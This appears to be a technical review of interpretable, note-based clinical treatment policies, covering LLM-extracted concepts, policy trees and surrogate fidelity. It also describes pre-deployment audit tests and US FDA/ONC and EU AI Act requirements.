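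Probabilities do better than yes/no answers in every row, but they are harder to interpret. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of a model deciding whether a bird has a grey breast. For a bird with a blue breast, a person would answer 0, but the model might answer 0.2, which gives the next stage information about the bird unrelated to the question. Likewise, a split at "probability of heavy calcification above 0.37" may use information that its label does not mention, which is a milder form of the problem with component 14. Some of the accuracy lost by switching to yes/no answers may therefore have come from information outside the questions.

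Named variables may have an advantage when there are few patients, because a handful of relevant columns is easier to learn from than hundreds of unnamed ones. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) predicted whether prostate cancer would return within five years in 147 patients. Oncologists and data scientists spent about a year defining variables and extracting them from the notes by hand. The researchers also built SNOW, a system in which one language-model agent proposes variables, another extracts them, and a third checks a sample against the notes and sends faulty variables back.

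The AUC was 0.691 with the structured fields alone. It rose to 0.761 with SNOW's variables and to 0.771 with hand-extracted variables. None of 14 ways to add embeddings or word counts, including Longformer embeddings, beat the structured fields alone.

The order is plausible, but only 11 patients had a recurrence, so the standard formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than any of these gains. The smaller errors in the paper measure only how the results vary when the same patients are split differently.

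Two studies from 2026 suggest that embeddings and named variables capture partly different things. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* reports an AUC of 0.781 for tabular features and 0.792 for embeddings, a difference far smaller than the spread of about 0.08. The combined model used CT findings and laboratory tests as tabular features. Descriptions of the intensive-care stay and of skull surgery were more useful as embeddings, perhaps because surgery notes indicate what kind of bleeding the surgeon found, though a direct question could also have captured that.

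*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) used non-medical data from Kickstarter, Amazon and Stack Overflow. Variables made by a language model did better than embeddings in two of the three datasets, and the two together did best in all three. In two datasets, adding embeddings to ten such variables raised the AUC from 0.837 to 0.848 and from 0.932 to 0.961. The variables therefore left out a little useful information from the text.

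### Letting a language model choose the questions

A concept-bottleneck model first finds the values of a few concepts that people can understand, then predicts from those values alone. CHiLL works this way, using questions from experts as its concepts, but experts can overlook things. After writing 105 questions, a radiologist still noticed many useful findings that the list did not cover.

BC-LLM, the method of Feng and colleagues, has a language model propose the concepts and then tests them on data:

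1. The language model lists key phrases from each note and proposes a starting set of questions.
2. The software drops one question and uses part of the data to find which phrases best predict what the remaining questions miss.
3. The language model proposes replacement questions based on those phrases and answers them for every patient.
4. The software compares the old and new questions on the rest of the data. It always accepts a replacement that makes the observed outcomes more likely. If the replacement makes them half as likely, it accepts it about half the time.

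It repeats this for each question, usually for five rounds. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds the best set of questions as the data grow, even if many of the language model's proposals are bad.

They tried it on predicting readmission after heart failure, using 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing. A hospital's existing tabular model had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the notes raised it to 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance. When the language model proposed questions only once, without the search, the AUC was 0.59.

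Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for the other methods. Some concepts were specific, such as uncontrolled diabetes, but others, such as "complex medical history", would be hard for two doctors to judge the same way. BC-LLM also averages its predictions over several sets of questions, so a reader has more than one model to inspect.

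Narain and colleagues show both the benefit of named concepts and a way to overestimate it. They identified acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients. Using concepts from the notes, such as pneumonia and heart failure, reduced missed cases from 77 to 22 but raised false alarms from 46 to 55. In one patient, the language model wrongly reported a cardiac arrest, which turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Correcting that answer restored the diagnosis, a fix that would be impossible with an embedding.

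However, one of their questions asked whether the text as a whole suggested ARDS, the condition they wanted to predict. They argue that the notes are independent of the labels, but the clinician who assigned the labels had reviewed the notes. They also took most concepts from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. That is reasonable for labelling old records, but a treatment policy has to make decisions during the stay, before the summary is written.

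### Trees that need no surrogate

Once the notes have been converted into readable columns, a hospital may not need a policy network. Amram and colleagues fit their Optimal Policy Tree directly to the reward matrix, so the tree doesn't have to copy a network.

An Optimal Policy Tree can differ from a mirrored tree even with the same columns and number of leaves. Suppose a leaf contains 100 patients. Surgery lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for 60 of them and raises it by ten percentage points for the other 40, and no available split separates the two groups. A network that can tell them apart recommends surgery for the 60. A mirrored tree uses the network's most common recommendation in the leaf, so it recommends surgery for all 100, which leads to 3.4 more expected deaths than operating on nobody (40 × 0.10 − 60 × 0.01). An Optimal Policy Tree adds up the estimated risks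 and recommends against surgery, but a single extreme entry in the reward matrix can also change a leaf's recommendation.

*An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to recommend either open surgery (SAVR) or a catheter procedure (TAVR) for replacing the aortic valve. The tree, designed to reduce deaths within five years, has five leaves and splits on two CT measurements of the patient's anatomy, the heart's pumping strength, and albumin, a blood protein that is often low in frail patients. It does not use notes.

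The estimated reduction in mortality was about 20% at the hospital that supplied the training data and 13 to 14% at a second hospital. The first figure comes from the 236 patients the tree was trained on, of whom 18 died. In three of the five leaves, only one or two patients died, so different outcomes for a few patients could have reversed some recommendations. The second hospital had no CT measurements, so the researchers estimated them, and the branch each patient took there depended partly on those estimates.

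A cardiologist can read the whole tree in a minute but can't see how Stoumpou and colleagues arrived at the estimates behind it. To offset confounding that remained after matching similar patients, they gave extra weight to patients who died after the treatment that looked better on average and to patients who survived after the one that looked worse. They tried different weights and chose 1.8, partly because the resulting tree looked clinically plausible. A different weight could have given a different tree that was just as readable.

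*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a different search. It treats each path through a tree as one rule, such as "if calcification is heavy and the patient is over 80, use Evolut". The software picks a small set of rules that don't overlap and together give the best estimated outcome. There are too many possible rules to list, so it starts with a few and adds only promising ones. A split can have more than two branches, and a variable appears at most once on any path, which keeps the rules short. Answers such as "yes", "no" and "not mentioned" fit this format well, while a note component would first have to be cut into ranges.

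COAT can also estimate outcomes from more information than its tree uses, so a hospital could use the notes only to correct for confounding.

The evidence for COAT comes from a 17-week airline pilot, in which it raised revenue from seat upgrades by 6.9% per booking. Drissi and colleagues point out that companies often set prices using recorded data, which makes it plausible that the data include every confounder. Doctors often act on what they see at the bedside or read in a report, so that assumption is much less plausible in a hospital.

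### Hybrids that keep part of the network

*Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (Sun and Tsiourvas, 2023) introduced the prescriptive network that Tsiourvas converts exactly into a tree. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so for any patient it is either on or off. Once we know which neurons are on, the predicted outcome of each treatment is an ordinary weighted sum.

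In their small example, there are two fields, x1 and x2, and two neurons. Both neurons are on when x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 0.5. The predicted outcomes are then

treatment A: 1.5 · x1 + 2.5 · x2 − 1

treatment B: −0.5 · x1 − 1.5 · x2 + 0.5

Lower is better, so the network recommends A when 2 · x1 + 4 · x2 < 1.5. A tree can reproduce this with three slanted splits, one for each neuron and one to compare the treatments.

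The exact tree can be enormous for larger networks. Its depth can reach N + K(K − 1)/2 for N neurons and K treatments. The main network that Sun and Tsiourvas tested had 500 neurons and three treatments, which gives a maximum depth of 503. In practice, the trees are much smaller because many neurons never switch.

They tested the network on choosing between a low, medium and high dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The data include the dose that doctors eventually found to be right for each of 4,416 patients, so correct recommendations can be counted without a reward matrix. The full network was right for 68.3% of patients. A readable version with five neurons, each using a single field, was right for 64.5%. Existing prescriptive trees reached 65.0%, and fitting one linear regression per dose group and picking the best prediction reached 66.7%. In this test, making the network readable removed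 its advantage over simpler methods.

These data contain no notes. If note components were among the inputs, the slanted splits would be as hard to interpret as the components themselves. A slanted split on named variables would resemble the risk scores doctors already use, which assign points for factors such as calcification and age. The network can also enforce rules, such as never recommending surgery to a patient who has refused it, but a hospital can write such a rule only if the refusal has its own column.

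Perakis and Tsiourvas (2023), in *Neural-Informed Decision Trees*, keep the tree's splits readable by using only the original fields. Each leaf then predicts with a weighted sum of those fields and the numbers from the last hidden layer of a trained network. On 15 public datasets, these trees matched or beat every other kind of tree tested, and on eight of them they beat the network. In a warfarin example with 3,109 patients, 60.8% of predictions were within 7 mg of the correct weekly dose. Learning to predict doses from known correct answers is easier than learning a treatment policy from outcomes.

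If such a tree used note embeddings, its paths would remain readable, but two patients in the same leaf could get different recommendations for reasons nobody can read. A tree with a single leaf could reproduce the network, because it could copy the weights of the network's last layer. The number of readable splits therefore doesn't show how much of the decision they explain. To judge that, a hospital would need to know how often the recommendation changes when the network's numbers are replaced with their averages.

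### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for models that are transparent from the start in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that isn't completely faithful is wrong for some patients, as the mirrored valve trees are.

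Rudin also argues that transparent models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. The fields in a record are already features of this kind. Turning a note into named variables, unlike embedding it, is an attempt to give it such features too. How well this works depends on whether anyone asked the right questions, whether the answers are correct, and how much of the note they leave out.

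Leaving out a question can do more harm than slightly reducing predictive accuracy. Feng and colleagues point out that omitting an important concept can mislead people about which of the remaining ones matter. If nobody asks about bleeding, a tree may split on low blood pressure instead, and readers may conclude that blood pressure determines who needs surgery. In a treatment policy, a missing confounder can also reverse the recommendation. An embedding, by contrast, may retain some information about a finding that nobody thought to ask about.

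The effect of the language model's wrong answers is easier to calculate. In the earlier liver example, mortality was 20% when only the 100 bleeding patients out of 200 had surgery and 22.5% when everyone did. Suppose the model misses bleeding in 15 of those 100 patients and wrongly reports it in five of the others. Mortality rises to 21.6%, still better than operating on everyone. If it missed 25 and made no other errors, mortality would be 22.5%, the same as if the hospital ignored the notes and operated on everyone.

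Wrong answers also leave some of the confounding in place. With the 15 and five errors above, and assuming they are unrelated to treatment and outcome, surgery would appear to lower the risk of death by 12.6 points for patients recorded as bleeding, instead of the true 18.6. For the others, it would appear to raise the risk by 9.3 points instead of 1.6. The recommendations stay the same in this example, but they might change if the true benefit were smaller.

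This approach is still partly opaque because the language model that answers the questions is a black box, but people can check its answers. A doctor can compare "still bleeding: yes" with the report in a few seconds, especially if the model also has to quote the sentence it relied on. Language models have improved a great deal since these studies, so wrong answers are probably less of a problem now than missing questions.

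A hospital could look for missing questions by testing whether the embeddings contain useful information that the named variables leave out. It would estimate treatment effects from the fields and named variables, then train a second model that uses the note components to predict the remaining errors in the doubly robust scores. If the second model could predict these errors for new patients, doctors could read the notes with the largest predicted errors and write new questions about what they found. With only 361 training patients, as in the liver data, the test would probably detect only the largest omissions.

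## Checking such a policy before deployment

The necessary checks depend on which model will make the recommendations. A hospital can install the policy network and show doctors a decision tree as the explanation, or it can install only the tree.

If a hospital installs the network and uses a tree to explain it, the explanation is wrong whenever the two models disagree. Bertsimas and colleagues fitted trees to their multimodal valve networks, and the trees agreed with the networks on 75.73% of the training patients. At that rate, a tree would give the wrong explanation for 243 of every 1,000 recommendations. That is probably a minimum, because agreement may be lower for new patients.

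If the hospital installs the tree, it has to check whether the tree's own recommendations are good and whether doctors can understand its splits. Fidelity to the network no longer matters, and a tree that copies the network perfectly still fails the second check if it splits on component 14.

### Agreement for each treatment and patient group

For the network option, the hospital should run both models on recent patients who were not in the training data. It doesn't need to know these patients' outcomes, so it can include patients from last month.

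Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 760 of 1,000 new valve patients. The network recommends the Sapien valve for 700 of them, and the tree matches 640 of these recommendations (91%). The network recommends the Evolut for the other 300, and the tree matches only 120 of these (40%). A doctor who wants to know why the network recommended an Evolut will therefore usually see a tree that recommends the Sapien.

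The same 760 matches could also be spread unevenly across patients. If the tree matches 640 of the 800 patients who have a CT report and 120 of the 200 who don't, agreement is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. For a policy that uses notes, it makes sense to check agreement separately for patients with missing reports, very long records or reports from another hospital, as well as for the usual groups by age, sex and race.

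Estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 50 patients and 76% agreement, the 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction. Narrowing that to five points requires about 280 patients, which could take several years of valve replacements to reach for a rare group.

### Trees that recommend one treatment to everyone

A developer could show the hospital a tree that branches even though the same procedure often produces constant trees, as it did for 12 of the 25 multimodal liver networks.

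Refitting the tree on different random halves of the data quickly reveals whether it tends to come out constant. If each refit has a 48% chance of giving a constant tree, five refits would produce at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.52^5). In the valve data, where only one multimodal tree in 25 was constant, five refits would produce one only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.96^5), but the problem is also much smaller there.

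The hospital should also count how many patients get each treatment. A tree can branch and still recommend surgery for only three of 361 patients, which makes it almost as uninformative as one that recommends the same treatment for everyone.

### Swapping notes between similar patients

Fidelity doesn't show how much the notes affect the recommendations. To measure that, an auditor can pair patients whose tabular fields are nearly the same, swap their notes and run the network again.

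Suppose there are 400 pairs, and the network changes its recommendation for 120 of the 800 patients. The notes then determine the treatment for at least 15% of these patients. If the tree changes its recommendation for only 30 of the 120, it misses three-quarters of the changes, however high its overall fidelity.

If almost nothing changes, the hospital has good reason to remove the notes from the policy's inputs and use them only to estimate outcomes. But the two notes in a pair may happen to be similar, so a low count of changes is more convincing when the auditor tries several partners for each patient.

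Swapping can also create contradictory records. For example, a report may list a 23 mm valve ring when the table lists 26 mm. Matching patients on the measurements that reports usually repeat from the table avoids most of these contradictions.

The test can't show whether the notes affect the recommendation for a good reason. The network might be responding to "still bleeding" or to "scheduled for surgery", and an auditor has to edit the notes to find out which.

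### Editing the text

Three kinds of edit are useful, and each has a different expected result:

| Edit | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences about the planned treatment | Same recommendation | Treatment leakage |
| Reverse a finding, such as "still bleeding" | Preference moves the way a doctor would expect | The policy ignores or misreads the finding |
| Reword the note but keep its meaning | Same recommendation | The policy responds to writing style |

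The edited note has to go through the same language model and the same compression as the original. If the auditor refits the principal component analysis, all the note components may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Suppose 200 notes contain a sentence about the planned treatment, and deleting it changes 30 recommendations. Some of these changes may occur because any deletion slightly changes the embedding. As a control, the auditor should separately delete an unrelated sentence of similar length from each note. If that changes six recommendations, the plan sentences account for about 24 changes, or 12% of the 200 recommendations.

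Passing this test does not rule out leakage in training, where the same sentences may have distorted the reward matrix. To check for this leakage, the developer has to delete the sentences from the training notes, rebuild the reward matrix and retrain the policy.

For the second edit, surgeons could choose 50 notes in which the bleeding should decide whether to operate. If reversing the finding changes only ten recommendations, the auditor should look at the share the network gives to surgery in the other 40. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is in the right direction even though the recommendation stays the same, while a fall to 0.89 means the finding hardly affects the network's output.

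Sometimes the note components won't change at all, most likely because the sentence comes after the language model's length limit and the network never received it. This is worth testing with findings near the end of long records.

For the third edit, a language model can reword the notes, and a doctor can check that the meaning is the same. If nine of 100 recommendations change, the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%. A change is not very worrying if the network had given the patient's two treatments nearly equal shares. But if it had given one valve a share of 0.95 and rewording the note reverses the recommendation, the policy depends on how the radiologist writes.

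All these edits also work on an installed tree. They can change the result only at splits that use note components or variables extracted from notes, so the cause of any change is easier to find.

### Checking when each note was written

An auditor also needs to know whether each note existed when the doctor made the decision. Hospital records often contain several timestamps for one note, such as when the doctor opened it, signed it and later amended it. The auditor needs the one that shows when the text used in the data was complete.

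A clinical note used as input to the policy should be signed before the treatment decision, not just before the treatment. Suppose a surgeon decides at 11:00 to operate, signs a note about the decision at 12:30 and starts the operation at 14:00. A check that only requires notes to be signed before the operation starts would accept this note, although it records a choice the surgeon had already made.

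Checking notes against the time treatment was ordered, rather than the time it started, can exclude many more of them. Suppose that 60 of 2,000 notes were written after treatment started and 240 were written after it was ordered. Checking only against the start would leave in 180 notes that the policy could not have had in real use. The auditor should remove them and run the policy again. If 90 of 700 recommendations change, the published results describe a policy that the hospital could not use in practice.

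Timestamps don't catch a plan that a doctor writes down before giving the order, so the hospital still needs the deletion test.

### Having clinicians review the disagreements

The cases where the tree and the network disagree are a natural place to look for harmful recommendations. The hospital should draw these cases at random, because a developer who picks them may pick reassuring ones. Reviewers should decide on a treatment before they see what either model recommends.

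If clinicians review 100 of these cases and find no harmful recommendation by the network, the harmful share could still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is the value of p for which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If the models disagree on 24% of patients, a limit of 2.95% of the disagreements is about seven patients in every 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 300 cases with none harmful. One harmful case among the first 100 raises the limit to 4.7%.

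This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful recommendation. The hospital can test the reviewers by mixing in 20 recommendations that it knows to be harmful. If they find 14, they detect about 70% of harmful recommendations, and the limit for 100 clean cases rises from 2.95% to about 4.2%.

Reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that both models make. In the liver example, the tree copies the biased tabular policy perfectly, so there would be no disagreements to review. The hospital therefore needs a second random sample of cases where the models agree. SAFER's conformal selection, which withholds uncertain recommendations, would reduce the number of cases to review but not replace the review.

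### A framework built for review by clinicians

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, designed a policy so that clinicians could inspect all of it. The policy chooses among fluids, vasopressors, both or neither for intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They used only structured fields from 15,653 stays in MIMIC-III.

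The training data contained 102,844 hourly time points with low blood pressure, too many to review. Zhang and colleagues found the ones where doctors had treated similar patients differently and grouped them into 19 "decision regions". The policy makes a recommendation only in these regions and otherwise follows usual practice. For each region, clinicians can see the patients' average measurements, what doctors did, what happened next and what the policy recommends.

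The review found recommendations worth checking further. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients had poor outcomes regardless of treatment, so the software estimated little benefit from treating them. In another region, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of both and needed extra oxygen. Doctors may withhold fluids from such patients to avoid fluid buildup in the lungs.

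Zhang and colleagues also changed the model in response to clinicians' comments, adding fields the clinicians considered important and restricting the policy to patients below a blood-pressure limit. They report that the estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37. This is weak evidence of improvement because the scores don't match the description of the method. The survival-based version uses a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, which can't produce a negative value, yet its estimated value is −0.30.

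The study shows that clinicians can find questionable recommendations when they have only 19 to review. It doesn't measure how many bad recommendations they would miss, and nobody used the policy on patients.

Zhang and colleagues picked 50 patients for whom the doctor and the policy disagreed, then read the progress notes from around that time to find out why. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for the specific treatments. This is nearly the worst combination for a policy that learns from notes, because plans can leak the treatment while the reasons that might correct for confounding are missing. The sample was small and covered only one type of note, and radiology reports may well be better.

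Decision regions have a related weakness. If a confounder that appears only in the notes led doctors to treat similar patients differently, the method would count this as disagreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some regions may have unmeasured confounders. Before accepting a recommendation for such a region, reviewers could compare the notes of patients who got different treatments.

### Race and writing habits in the notes

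Clinicians reviewing a policy can't find everything a network learns from text. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes. Models could still identify patients' self-reported race from the remaining text, but human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes reproduced existing racial bias in treatment decisions.

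In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages to language models in ways that should not matter medically, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. The models then advised patients to manage their condition at home more often. The study did not test doctors' notes, and its models had not learned a treatment policy from outcomes. But an embedding also depends on wording, so similar changes in wording could plausibly alter the recommendations of a policy that uses one.

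Leaving race out of the table is therefore not enough to keep information about it from the network. A hospital can check whether a small model predicts race more accurately from the 32 note components than from the fields alone. If it does, the note components give the network information about race, though the network may not use it.

Swapping notes between patients tests whether differences between Black and white patients' notes change the network's recommendations. Suppose an auditor matches 300 Black patients with 300 white patients who have similar fields, then runs the network on each patient's fields twice, once with each note from the pair. If the network recommends surgery for 40% of the 600 patients with the white patients' notes and 34% with the Black patients' notes, the fields can't explain the gap, because they are the same in both runs. Some of the gap could still come from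 real medical differences that only the notes describe. Clinicians should read the pairs where the recommendation changed and look for a finding that justifies the change.

The auditor can use the same method to test the effect of writing habits. If one radiologist dictates full reports and another uses a short template, the auditor can match their patients by fields and swap the reports.

### The FDA's test: can a clinician review the basis?

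US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which software the FDA intends to regulate. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a full transcript of the version dated January 29.

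To stay outside the definition, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

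Clinical notes meet the first two criteria. The FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information, so a policy can use it. Software that measured the valve ring from the CT scan itself would be a device.

The third criterion affects how the software presents its result. The FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments but not a single specific treatment, unless only one option is clinically appropriate. Either valve is an option for many patients, so software that displays only "Evolut" would probably fail this criterion, while software that ranks the two valves might pass.

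The fourth criterion is the hardest for a policy that uses notes to meet. The FDA does not consider it met when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Policies for treating sepsis or bleeding liver injuries therefore probably count as devices, however clear their explanations are. Doctors usually have more time when choosing a valve for a planned procedure.

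Even then, the FDA wants recommendations to be based on information that the professional can understand, such as "data points whose meaning is well understood by the intended user". A cardiologist understands age and valve size but not component 14. A named variable such as "heavy calcification: yes", shown with the sentence it came from, is much more likely to meet this standard.

One of the FDA's examples is close to a multimodal policy. The software uses a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still classifies it as a device because doctors can't tell what information it takes from the radiologist's report, don't get enough detail about the training and validation data, and can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. A valve policy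 that used note embeddings and displayed only its ranking would, at the least, also fail to show doctors what information it took from the notes and which key variables influenced the ranking.

The guidance does not discuss surrogate models. But if a hospital installs a network and shows doctors a tree that disagrees with it on 24% of patients, the doctors are reviewing the wrong basis for the network's recommendations for those patients. This arrangement would be hard to defend as meeting the fourth criterion. The case would be stronger if the hospital installed the tree itself, provided its splits are readable.

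The FDA also recommends that the software alert doctors to missing or unexpected inputs. A policy that fills in average note components when a patient has no CT report should therefore display that it has done so.

Software that fails the test is a device, so the FDA's device requirements can apply, which may include clearance or approval before sale. Failing the test doesn't by itself prevent a hospital from using the software.

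### US certification no longer asks for model cards

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC calls this the AI "model card". It covers the tool's intended use, known risks, validation and performance. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that the card also describes the training data and inputs.

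A treatment policy counts as a predictive tool because the definition quoted in DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) includes software that outputs a recommendation. However, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* limits the duty to tools that a developer supplies as part of a certified product, so the duty never covered a policy that a hospital builds for itself from its own notes.

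ONC is now ending the requirement. Its proposal, summarised in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, including the one that requires model cards. The final rule, known as HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model card requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, so the old duties formally apply until then.

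Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. That objection seems right for a policy that uses notes. A hospital committee needs a description of the training data to judge whether the notes resemble its own hospital's, even if a cardiologist has little use for that description while treating a patient.

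The cards described the tool in general, so a doctor could not use them to find out which sentence in a note affected a particular recommendation. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the cards had to include the fidelity of a surrogate tree.

Hospitals that buy a policy will now have to ask for this information in the contract. For a multimodal policy, they should ask for the types of notes it uses, the rule for excluding late notes, the version of the language model, and, if the vendor supplies a tree, its held-out fidelity for each treatment. The hospital also needs permission to run the policy on edited notes so that it can do the swapping and editing tests. It should repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the language model, because the note components will also change.

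Nonalgorithmic also recommends recording every output that staff reverse, and gives an example from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In a pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests it had not approved (22 of every 38). These decisions were about payment, not treatment, but without records of the review nobody would know how often clinicians changed the AI's decision.

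### The EU's duties apply later

In the EU, software that recommends treatments is normally a medical device that an outside body has to assess. That also makes it a high-risk system under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits, are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and can disregard or override it.

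Neither article requires a model that people can read, and neither sets a minimum fidelity for a surrogate. A developer could probably comply with both using a network, if doctors get enough information to interpret its recommendations. When a recommendation depends on a note, that information should at least include which report the system used and what it took from it. A doctor who sees only the value of a note component has no sensible basis for overriding the recommendation.

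Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for emergency triage, which decide how urgently patients need care, but not treatment recommendations in general. A patient whose doctor chose a valve with the help of a policy would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under this article.

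None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A valve policy would therefore have until August 2028.
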